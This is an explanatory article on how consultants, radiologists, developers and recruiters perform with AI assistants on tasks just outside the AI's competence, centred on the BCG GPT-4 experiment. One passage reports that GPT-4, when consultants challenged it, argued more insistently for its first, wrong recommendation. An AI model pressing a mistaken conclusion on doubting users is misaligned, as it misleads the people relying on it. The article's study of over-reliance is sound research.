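# How professionals perform on tasks just outside an AI assistant's competence

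## Tasks just outside an AI assistant's competence and how experiments test for harm

An AI assistant is a program that people consult while they do their own work, such as a chatbot that drafts a client memo, a classifier that estimates from an X-ray how likely a disease is, or a coding tool that writes part of a program. Many assistants released since late 2022 run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large bodies of text. Assistants usually improve productivity. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *AI and jobs* and put the gains at roughly 20 to 60% in controlled experiments and 15 to 30% in field experiments.

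In a few experiments, experienced consultants, radiologists and software developers did worse with an AI assistant than without one on certain tasks or cases, though the developers believed that it had helped them. The risk is greatest on tasks just outside the assistant's competence. The AI tends to give wrong or misleading answers on these tasks, but they resemble work it does well, so a sensible person might delegate them. Tasks far outside its competence cause little harm of this kind because professionals don't ask an AI to do them. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists housework among the things that general-purpose AI systems cannot yet do.

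### The jagged frontier

The uneven boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks it does badly is usually called the "jagged frontier." Tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in September 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The paper reports an experiment that gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The task outside GPT-4's competence was a strategy case in which the interview notes changed what the spreadsheet seemed to show. For a consultant, it was ordinary work, about as demanding as the product-launch exercise that GPT-4 handled well.

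The article describes the frontier in two ways. In its abstract, the frontier separates tasks on which AI assistance improves people's performance from tasks on which assistance worsens it. Elsewhere, a task is outside the frontier if the AI's own output is inaccurate. Under the first description, the claim that AI harms workers outside the frontier is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. The second is more useful because experiments can test whether harm occurs, since a person may catch the AI's mistake. On this description, a task is outside the frontier when a given AI, at a given date, tends to give a wrong or misleading answer to it. This also fits the researchers' method, since they pretested their tasks with the AI several times before the experiment began.

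Whether a task lies outside an AI assistant's competence depends on the model and the date. The consultants used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. The frontier also differs between models of the same generation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 615 questions drawn from business cases. All three models scored 70% or less on only 43 of the questions (7%), and one model often got what another missed. Someone who could pick the best of the three answers every time would have scored 92.8%, which is 4.5 percentage points above the best single model. The models worked alone and lost marks mostly for incomplete answers, so these figures cannot show how well people would have used the output.

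### Why workers have trouble seeing the boundary

To avoid using AI on tasks beyond its competence, workers need to know which tasks those are, and a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide. A colleague who can do a hard analysis can usually do an easier one, but some language models of 2023 produced good business ideas and stumbled over basic arithmetic. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the developers gave no guidance on the best way to use these models, so users learned by trial and error and from one another on online forums.

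The errors are also hard to spot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain that language models can state fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, with the citations and orderly structure that readers associate with expertise. A language model's errors may lack the traces that a weak human analyst tends to leave, such as a gap in the argument or a misplaced hedge. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing six court cases that did not exist, and the citations had evidently looked real.

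An assistant's success on nearby tasks can also lead people to use it on tasks it does badly. A consulting project or a week of programming consists of many linked tasks, and a user who has just seen an assistant do four of them well has good reason to try it on the fifth. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the consulting study, warns that professionals have "no obvious signal" of whether a task is within the assistant's competence.

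The worker in this situation lacks calibration, the match between how far a person trusts the AI on a type of task and how often it is right on that type. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on market summaries and 40% of the time on cases that require comparing figures with interviews, and a consultant does equal numbers of both. If she gives the assistant 65% trust on everything, her trust matches its average accuracy but is 25 points too low for the summaries and 25 points too high for the cases.

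Over-reliance means accepting AI output in cases where one's own judgement would have been better. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from poor calibration, which is a state of mind, because people also rely on a tool to save time or effort, without trusting it much. Researchers define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice, even by people who would have been wrong unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires knowing the person's own answer, the AI's advice and the final answer. Under this definition, people have over-relied if they abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice, and under-relied if they keep a wrong answer after seeing right advice. When the first answer and the advice already agree, researchers can't infer anything about reliance from the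 result.

### What the control group is for

An AI assistant harms performance if its users would have done better without it. Researchers can't observe this directly, because no one can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Comparing people who choose to use AI with those who don't is unreliable, because early adopters are more often men and more confident with technology, and those differences could by themselves produce a gap in results. Researchers therefore assign access to the AI at random and use the participants without it as a control group. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except access to the AI.

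Researchers randomise different things depending on how expensive participants are to recruit. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 758 consultants and could split them into separate groups. Radiologists are expensive to recruit, so Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 of them read X-rays both with and without AI predictions, and compared each radiologist's performance under the two conditions. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had only 16 developers, so they randomised the 246 tasks instead, allowing AI on some and forbidding it on others.

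The consultants who used GPT-4 did not first answer the case without it, so no one can tell whether the AI misled a particular consultant. The control group therefore also serves as the baseline for how often consultants err unaided. About 16% of that group got the case wrong, and only wrong answers above that rate among the assisted consultants count as harm.

Another common yardstick is synergy, which does not test for harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes synergy, in which a person and an AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone, from human augmentation, in which a person with AI beats the same person alone. If a doctor is right on 70% of cases, an AI on 85%, and the two together on 78%, the AI has improved the doctor's accuracy by eight percentage points, but the AI alone would have been more accurate than the pair. The lack of synergy may be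 a good reason to redesign the work, but it does not mean the AI made the doctor worse.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), is the largest collection of results, and its average effect is positive or negative depending on the baseline. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among participants. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This second result does not show that AI makes people worse, because the baseline is not always the person working alone. Results also vary widely, and real differences between experiments, not chance, account for more than 90% of that variation.

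*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers, found that pairing people with AI brought gains where the people were better than the AI, and losses where the AI was better. This finding does not rule out harm outside the frontier, because an AI that is weaker than people over a whole set of cases can still be right on most of them and catch some of their mistakes, whereas outside the frontier it is usually wrong and can catch few. Few experiments test tasks outside the frontier. By the count of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, over 70% of the experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks, and most use GPT-based models, so the favourable averages come largely from settings where harm was least likely to appear.

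### Wrong answers, slower work and false beliefs

"Did worse" can mean that workers gave more wrong answers or that they took longer, and one can happen without the other. Workers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed or accuracy can also differ from what researchers measured. The consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often but finished sooner. The developers took 19% longer with AI and turned in code of similar quality, yet estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. Because AI hurt the two groups in different ways, the same remedy probably would not work for both.

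| Study | AI tested | Accuracy or quality | Time | Perceived effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, April 2023 | Right or wrong recommendation; graders' scores for coherence | Yes | None reported |
| Agarwal and colleagues | CheXpert, an X-ray classifier from 2019 | Agreement with a panel of five chest specialists | Yes | No; a closing survey of opinions about the AI |
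| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February to June 2025 | Comparison of the submitted code | Yes, the main outcome | Yes, forecasts before and estimates after |

Only the software study, then, can show directly that workers misjudged how the AI affected their work. Among the other studies, the survey of radiologists comes closest, and 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate. But that is an opinion of the tool, and a radiologist can be right that a classifier is accurate even if seeing its output makes his own readings worse.

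The studies also differ in how directly they test tasks outside the frontier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed their case so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. CheXpert was a good classifier, more accurate than 78% of the radiologists who used it, and the harm came on cases where its predictions were uncertain. The developers worked on real items from their own projects, which were not chosen to be hard for the AI. The consulting study gives the most direct evidence about a task outside the frontier, though it rests on a single task. The other two address the broader question of whether access to an imperfect assistant can leave a skilled person worse off.

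### Why optional help should not hurt

The consultants "did not need to rely on AI's output" to complete the task, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues observe, and the developers could choose not to use AI even on the work where it was allowed. The experiments randomised access to AI, which only adds an option. Workers with access can still ignore the assistant and do everything they could do without it, so their best available course of action cannot be worse than before. Economists similarly argue that a decision-maker who knows how reliable a source is, and who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, never loses on average by consulting it. Agarwal and colleagues use this as their benchmark, and their radiologists fell short of it for a range of AI predictions.

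The fault in the argument is likely to lie in its conditions. It assumes that workers know how far to trust the AI on a particular task, which is hard to know when the frontier is jagged. It also assumes that reading and checking the AI's output takes no time, but for the developers that time was part of the outcome. And it implies only that workers do no worse by their own standards, so a person may knowingly accept a slightly poorer answer in exchange for less work. That trade is a less plausible explanation of the consulting result, because the firm rewarded performance and gave no reward for finishing early.

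Researchers have offered three main explanations. The first is that workers stop checking: after an assistant has been right on neighbouring tasks, they pass on its answer with little scrutiny. The second is that experts do check, but make mistakes when combining the AI's advice with their own judgement, for instance by treating its reading of an X-ray as fresh evidence when both readings come from the same image. The third is that the harm comes from a few tasks that a particular model failed at a particular date, and is small compared with the gains on everything else.

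## The Boston Consulting Group experiment with GPT-4

All three explanations have to account for the result of one experiment. In May and June 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that accepts about 1% of its applicants, had 758 of its consultants work on realistic business tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without. Academics from Harvard, MIT, the Wharton School and Warwick Business School advised the firm on the design. BCG collected the data and gave them to the research team to analyze. The team was not wholly independent of BCG, since the 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* lists three BCG employees among its authors, and Karim Lakhani, one of the Harvard authors, advised the firm on AI strategy.

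### Participants, conditions and incentives

BCG's chief executive emailed the firm's individual contributors, the consultants who do casework without managing a team, to invite them to take part. Of the 852 who signed up, 758 finished, about 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. Roughly half of them had been at the firm for a year or less. All had filled in a survey some weeks earlier, and the researchers used their answers on gender, native language, office location, time at BCG and openness to new technology to balance the randomly assigned groups.

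Each consultant set aside five hours and worked in one of two arms. In the first, 385 consultants developed a new product, a kind of work GPT-4 did well. In the second, 373 consultants advised a company on strategy, using a case outside GPT-4's competence. Nobody did both, so the experiment cannot show whether the consultants who gained most from GPT-4 on the product tasks would also have been the ones to get the case wrong.

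The two arms ran in the same order. Everyone first did a baseline task without AI that closely resembled the main task, which gave the researchers a measure of each person's skill. The consultants then did the main task under one of three conditions:

- the control group worked without AI;
- the GPT-4 group had access to GPT-4;
- the overview group had the same access and also received a short course on how to prompt the model.

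For the experiment, BCG built a chat platform that worked much like ChatGPT and recorded every prompt and reply. All the assisted consultants had the same April 2023 version of GPT-4, with default settings, and 97.6% of them used it at least once during the main task.

The consultants had a financial reason to do well. An honest effort earned them credit for an "office contribution," which counted towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost that credit, and BCG reported the top 20% of performers' results to their supervisors. A senior head of office confirmed that the scheme matched the firm's normal appraisals, which ignore how many hours consultants spend on their work as long as they deliver it on time.

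### Gains on the product-launch tasks

The consultants in the first arm worked for an imaginary footwear company. They had 90 minutes for 18 linked tasks, including proposing ten ideas for a shoe, segmenting the market, writing a press release and outlining a long article about the whole process. Business school students scored the answers from 1 to 10.

GPT-4 helped on every measure. Answers averaged 4.4 in the control group, 5.7 in the GPT-4 group and 5.9 in the overview group, gains of about 30% and 34% over the control group. The control group completed 82% of the tasks, the GPT-4 group 91% and the overview group 93%. The assisted consultants also reached the last question about a quarter sooner. Specialists in shoe design later scored the same answers and found slightly larger gains in quality. The 2023 version of the paper, which used two graders per answer instead of three, reported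 a gain of more than 40%.

Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task improved more with GPT-4, scoring 43% above their own baseline, compared with 17% for the top half. This gap probably overstates how much AI evens out skill, because people who score unusually low on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, with or without help.

### The Kleding case

The strategy case concerned Kleding, a fictitious company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. Its chief executive, Harold Van Muylders, wanted to know which single brand to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write Van Muylders a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, defended the choice with data or quotations and proposed ways to improve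 the brand. The baseline task had used the same company and format, but asked which of three sales channels (Kleding's own stores, its franchised stores or its website) offered the most profit growth.

In the main task, the figures and interviews together favoured a different brand from the one GPT-4 tended to recommend. As an invented example, suppose the spreadsheet showed the children's brand growing fastest, but a manager mentioned in passing that most of the growth came from a one-off clearance sale. Someone who weighed both would favour another brand. The researchers report that GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when a user gave it the instructions, the data and the interviews.

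The researchers wanted a case that consultants would solve but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone pasted in the instructions. They adapted one of the business cases that BCG uses in job interviews, then tested it on the model and revised it several times before the experiment began. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, recalls in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that it "wasn't easy" to find a task on which the AI could not reach the right answer. According to the 2023 version of the paper, GPT-4 was so capable that the team struggled to design a task on which skilled people would consistently beat it.

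Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, BCG staff who wrote up the results for business readers in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (2023), explain that the team made the case complex enough for GPT-4's first answer to be wrong. A consultant could still solve it by relying on his or her own judgement or by prompting the model to think the problem through more carefully. Although choosing the brand was outside the frontier, GPT-4 was good at writing persuasive notes, so a consultant could hand in a polished note recommending the wrong brand.

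BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong. The researchers also had GPT-4 mark them, and it agreed with the human markers in more than 97% of cases. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not name the correct brand, which makes it hard for outsiders to test newer models on the same case.

### Results on the Kleding case

| | Control group | GPT-4 group | Overview group |
|---|---|---|---|
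| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence score (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were much more likely to recommend the wrong brand, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-4 had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the control group and the GPT-4 group would appear in about two of every thousand experiments, and a gap as large as the overview group's would be even rarer. Both results also pass a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

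Of the 244 assisted consultants, 85 got the case wrong. At the control group's error rate, about 38 would have done so. By the experiment's estimate, GPT-4 therefore caused about 47 of the wrong answers.

On average, the GPT-4 group took 18% less time than the control group, and the overview group took 30% less. Time pressure does not seem to explain the errors. Even the control group used only 38 minutes of the available hour, and the overview group submitted with more than half the hour left, so the consultants had time to go back to the interviews.

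#### Better notes for the wrong brand

Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was. The researchers did not tell the graders which brand was correct. GPT-4 raised the average score by 18%, and by 25% for consultants who had also received the overview.

The notes also improved with AI when the recommendation was wrong. Notes recommending the wrong brand averaged 5.3 without AI and, after adjusting for differences between participants, roughly 7 with it. Notes recommending the right brand without AI averaged just under 6. A chief executive who judged the notes on their argument alone would therefore have tended to prefer a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it.

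Part of this rise may come from a change in who got the case wrong. The 20 people in the control group who failed were probably weaker at this kind of work. The 85 assisted consultants who failed presumably included many who would have solved the case alone and who write better notes anyway. But this cannot explain all of the rise, because GPT-4 also improved the notes that recommended the right brand.

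Consulting managers often judge a junior colleague's analysis by reading the finished note, so an error is harder to catch when it is better argued. The experiment did not include such a review, and a manager who knew the client might have spotted the mistake.

#### Skill and time at the firm

Candelon and colleagues report that even the consultants who ranked highest on the baseline task performed 17% worse with GPT-4 than comparable consultants without it, and that the loss tended to be larger for weaker performers. However, the baseline task for this arm was a single case that BCG graded as right or wrong, so it ranks people only coarsely.

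Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than longer-serving colleagues. That estimate covers the whole arm, including the control group, so it suggests that newcomers found the case harder but does not show whether longer service reduced the harm from GPT-4.

### Why the loss appears as both 19% and 23%

Accounts of the experiment differ on how much worse consultants did with AI. According to the abstract of the journal article, consultants using AI were "19% less likely" to produce correct solutions. The 2023 abstract and the main text of the journal article give the difference as 19 percentage points. According to BCG's own report, consultants using AI performed 23% worse.

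Across the two assisted groups, 159 of 244 consultants (65.2%) chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of the control group. The difference is 19.3 percentage points, or 22.9% of the control group's rate, which is the figure BCG reports. The "19%" in the journal abstract is the difference in percentage points, so a reader who takes it as a relative fall will underestimate the loss.

The error rate rose from 15.5% to 34.8%, so consultants who used GPT-4 were more than twice as likely to be wrong. This may be the most useful way to state the result for a firm that has to pay for bad advice.

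The average combines two assisted groups whose results differed. The fall was 13.9 points (about 16% in relative terms) for consultants who had only GPT-4 and 24.5 points (about 29%) for those who also had the overview.

### What the prompting overview did

The overview lasted about half an hour and followed a format BCG calls "tell, show, and do." Consultants learned good practice in using GPT-4 from videos and documents, saw it applied to a sample task, and then practised with the model on the baseline task they had just finished by themselves. Consultants in the strategy arm also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and were cautioned against relying on it heavily for problem-solving.

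The course did not eliminate the harm, since the overview group still did clearly worse than the control group. It is much less certain that the course made matters worse. The overview group was 10.6 points less accurate than the GPT-4 group, but the p-value for that gap is between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on which participant characteristics the researchers adjust for. If the course had no effect on accuracy, a gap at least this large would still appear in 8 to 10% of such experiments. Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they treat a difference as established.

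Given the group sizes, the estimated effect of the half-hour course is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement in accuracy of about one point to a reduction of about 22 points. The experiment had enough participants to detect the large harm from GPT-4, but too few to measure the effect of adding the course.

The evidence that the course changed how people worked is stronger. The overview group finished almost five minutes sooner than the GPT-4 group, a statistically significant gap in every version of the analysis. In the product arm, consultants who had taken the course also kept more of GPT-4's wording in their answers. In the 2023 version, the researchers measured this by comparing each answer, character by character, with the most similar reply in that consultant's chat, on a scale where 1 means an exact copy. The most common average was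 about 0.87, so many consultants changed only a few words. Answers closer to GPT-4's text earned higher marks in that arm, but on the Kleding case, copying would have put the wrong brand in the note. This may be how the course hurt performance, if it did, but the researchers published the copying measure only for the product arm.

Candelon and colleagues also conjecture that the course made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, but the experiment did not measure confidence in a way that could test this. The practice session may also have played a part. Consultants tried GPT-4 on the sales-channel case, and if it handled that case well, they may have trusted it more on the brands, despite the warning. BCG's report does not give the model's result on the practice case. Since the course combined prompting advice, a warning and practice, the experiment could not separate their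 effects even if the 10.6-point gap were real.

The results do not support the statement in BCG's report that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers failed to challenge the tool's output. Of the 125 consultants who took the course, 75 recommended the right brand on a case that BCG had built so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Most of those 75 must have questioned the output, prompted the model further or worked out the answer themselves. It is fair to conclude only that a general warning shortly before the task did not protect the group as a whole.

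### How many consultants adopted GPT-4's answer

The results give the share of consultants who got the case wrong, but not the share who took their answer from GPT-4. That second share can be estimated by assuming that GPT-4's recommendation was always wrong and that the consultants who set it aside did as well as the control group, which was right 84.5% of the time.

Let *a* be the share of assisted consultants who adopted GPT-4's recommendation. They were all wrong, so only the others contribute right answers:

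share correct = (1 − *a*) × 84.5%

The share correct was 65.2%, so 1 − *a* is 65.2 ÷ 84.5, or 0.771, and *a*, the share who adopted the model's answer, is about 23%. The same method gives about 16% for the GPT-4 group and 29% for the overview group.

This 23% matches BCG's figure for the loss because, under these assumptions, both come from the same division. If 23% of the assisted consultants adopted a wrong answer, about one in six of them (3.5% of all assisted consultants) would have got the case wrong anyway. The remaining 19% or so would have got it right without GPT-4, which accounts for the 19-point drop.

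Neither assumption is certain. GPT-4 failed the case on a first attempt, but the researchers do not report how often it failed across many attempts, and some consultants may have prompted it into the right answer. If consultants who adopted its answer were right 30% of the time, the adoption rate would have to be about 35% to produce the same result.

The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Consultants who rejected GPT-4's answer may have been more careful than the others, in which case they probably did better than the control group. If 95% of them were right, about 31% of the assisted consultants adopted the wrong answer. But reading a confident, mistaken analysis may have made people's reasoning worse even when they rejected its conclusion. If only 75% of those who rejected it were right, about 13% of the assisted consultants adopted the wrong answer.

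If GPT-4's answer was always wrong, at most 35% of the assisted consultants could have adopted it, because only 35% got the case wrong. The other 65% got it right, even though the case was designed so that GPT-4 would mislead them. An explanation of the harm has to account for a substantial minority of consultants without implying that nearly everyone stopped thinking.

The arithmetic also does not distinguish a consultant who pasted in the answer unread from one who questioned the model for twenty minutes before accepting it. Many consultants told BCG informally afterwards that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. According to MIT Sloan, a later analysis of their chat logs found that when consultants challenged the model, it argued more insistently for its first conclusion.

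### What the researchers say about its limits

The most important limitation is that the evidence of harm comes from a single task, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues call "an inherent limitation" of their design. With 373 consultants, the estimate is fairly precise for the Kleding case, but it does not show how much the effect would vary across cases. The harm might have been small if the flaw in GPT-4's answer had been more obvious, or larger if it had been subtler. The 19 points are therefore not an estimate of the typical loss on tasks outside the frontier.

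The participants were early in their careers, and the researchers caution that more experienced managers might respond differently. A partner who has seen many companies misread their own sales figures might have been more suspicious of the spreadsheet, though the experiment did not test this.

The researchers preregistered the study, recording their design, conditions, outcomes and main analyses in advance so that they could not later pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result. The preregistration did not mention a "jagged frontier" or describe the tasks in detail, so it protects the comparison of groups with and without AI better than it protects the researchers' interpretation of that comparison. The omission matters less because the researchers say they had tested both sets of tasks on GPT-4 before any consultant started work. But readers have to trust them on this, since the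 preregistration does not show which task they expected GPT-4 to fail.

The researchers also acknowledge that some of their measures are subjective. Whether a recommendation was right is fairly objective, but the coherence scores and all the quality scores in the product arm depend on graders' opinions. They add that the results apply best to workplaces that reward quality within a deadline. In a call centre or a factory that pays for speed, workers might accept an AI's answer even more readily, or managers might tolerate more errors in exchange for faster work.

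Finally, the experiment encouraged the consultants to use AI, whereas many workplaces leave the decision to the individual. The result may therefore apply less directly to ordinary work. Some consultants who would normally have done such a case by themselves probably used GPT-4 because their firm had set up a platform and asked them to try it. The experiment may have understated the harm among willing users if these consultants were the most careful at checking GPT-4's work, or overstated it if they were the least practised at spotting its mistakes.

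## The view that workers stop checking the AI's answers

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Karim Lakhani, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and their co-authors attribute the loss in the BCG experiment mainly to consultants taking less care. They write that consultants "tended to overrely on AI" when the task needed closer human supervision. They call the danger "falling asleep at the wheel," a phrase from Dell'Acqua's earlier paper about recruiters. He compares the worker to the driver of a self-driving car, who pays less attention the better the car drives and so is unprepared on the rare occasion when a human must take over.

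On this view, workers can have sensible reasons to check less. Checking takes time and attention, and it helps only when it finds an error. A consultant who has seen GPT-4 give ten good answers has a reason to read the eleventh quickly, and on a jagged frontier she gets no warning that the eleventh task is different. Earlier studies of automation bias had shown that people can do worse when an automated system gives imperfect guidance. Dell'Acqua and his co-authors add that such losses can arise because the AI does so well on adjacent tasks. If they are right, better models would not necessarily end the harm, since each improvement gives workers more reason to check the AI's answers less carefully on the tasks that remain outside the frontier.

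This explanation makes two claims. The first is that workers put in less effort when they believe the AI is good, and the second is that they carry that belief from tasks it does well to a task it does badly. The BCG experiment did not test the second claim. The consultants who worked on the Kleding case never did the product-launch tasks, and those in the GPT-4 group first used the experiment's chat platform on the case itself. Any good answers that made them trust the AI would have come from their own earlier use of such tools or from GPT-4's help with other parts of the note. The main evidence for the first claim is Dell'Acqua's recruiter study, which, unlike the BCG experiment, varied the quality of the AI.

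### Why a better AI can lower effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, starts with a mathematical model of a recruiter who must decide whether to hire a candidate. The candidate is either good or not. An AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a number *a* measures how precise the AI is. At *a* = 1 the score is pure noise. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores bunch near 1 and the others' near 0. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the rules of probability give the chance *P* that a candidate with score *s* is good:

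P = p·s^(a−1) ÷ [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can act on this probability or study the application, which always reveals the right decision but reduces the payoff by *C*. A right decision is worth 1, so studying is worth 1 − *C*. Acting on the probability alone is worth *P* if the recruiter hires the candidate and 1 − *P* if not. Studying is therefore better only when the decision is uncertain enough that *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI moves *P* towards 0 or 1 for more candidates, so the recruiter studies fewer of them.

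As an illustration, suppose half the candidates are good and studying an application costs 0.2. The model then gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications the recruiter studies | Accuracy of recruiter and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 95.9% |
| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

The pair does worst with an AI of intermediate accuracy, which is good enough to discourage checking but still makes a fair number of mistakes. The model shows that a more accurate AI can lower the pair's accuracy, but whether it does so in a given job depends on how much effort checking takes. If the effort of studying is set at 0.3, for example, the pair is right 91% of the time with the 75% AI and 93% with the 85% AI.

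The result also depends on the assumption that checking always reveals the right answer. Dell'Acqua made it to simplify the mathematics, and he expects joint accuracy to dip in the same way if checking only makes the right answer more likely. The assumption fits the Kleding case reasonably well, since most consultants could solve it by themselves.

The recruiter in the model also knows how precise the AI is, so it is reasonable to skip the check and accept a few errors to save a lot of effort. Consultants facing a task outside the frontier do not know how precise the AI is on that task. They may trust it as much as was right for other tasks, and then the errors outweigh the saved effort.

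### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. He paid them their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to an interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' maths skills, so he knew the right answer for every applicant.

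Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. The two imperfect AIs were prediction programs that software engineers had written for a study published in 2020, before ChatGPT. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their AI was. They then judged four applications without AI and eight with it, and after each one learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback. Recruiters had to click buttons to see the details of each application, so Dell'Acqua counted clicks to measure how much they looked at. He also recorded the time they spent.

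The table below covers the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each figure for an AI group is the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
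| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI followed its advice less often than those with the 85% AI and spent about 11 seconds longer on each application. The time difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made recruiters less attentive, as his model predicts.

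However, recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly as long on each application as those without AI and clicked about as often, and the small difference in time could easily be chance. The effect on time came from the 75% AI, which made recruiters slower than everyone else. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a visibly flawed AI makes people more careful than that a good one makes them careless. The slower recruiters did not click significantly more, so they may have spent the extra time deciding what to do when they disagreed with the AI.

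#### How much accuracy the recruiters lost

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on time. Recruiters made almost the same share of right decisions with either imperfect AI, and a one-point gap like this would appear by chance about half the time. The gap is clearer on the second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but its p-value is still 0.05 or 0.06. Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the 85% AI more often made recruiters less accurate. That estimate divides the same gap in accuracy by the difference in how often the two groups followed the advice, so it is not separate evidence.

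Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear if the study were repeated. He points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several small ways. One had performed "very well" and the other "well," and one had made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes." Any of these phrases, or the percentages, could have caused the effect. He is more optimistic that the findings on time and effort would hold up.

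His larger objection is that recruiters with the 85% AI were right on only 74% of applications, when accepting every recommendation would have made them right on 85%. By that standard they checked too much. On Dell'Acqua's measure they rejected about 26 recommendations in every 100. To reach 74% accuracy, they must have corrected a mistake in about 8 of those rejections and overturned good advice in about 18, while accepting about 7 of the AI's 15 mistakes. Most of their errors therefore came from overruling the AI, which fits the evidence that experts give AI advice too little weight. These numbers are rough. The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided.

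Even the recruiters with the perfect AI rejected about 15% of its advice, although they had been told it was more than 99% accurate. The experiment also differs from the consulting case in how much a person's attention could help, which matters for the model. Without AI, recruiters were less accurate than either imperfect AI, so an attentive recruiter could add little. On the Kleding case the consultants were better than GPT-4, so relaxing could make their answers much worse.

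Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. It raised the accuracy of those who reported considerable experience by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for the others. The perfect AI helped the less experienced more, raising their accuracy by 16.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the experienced. Dell'Acqua infers that experienced recruiters tend to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is poor and hurts when it is perfect. According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the 75% AI also learned to work with it better. The main results do not show this, since their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second.

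Popular accounts have made the result sound stronger than it is. In *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, but in the working paper those with high-quality AI did slightly better. In an extract on Big Think, he links the recruiters to what happened to the BCG consultants. Harvard's HBS AI Institute still counts the study among its foundational research and now applies it to AI agents, which carry out many steps of work without supervision.

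### Three ways of working with GPT-4

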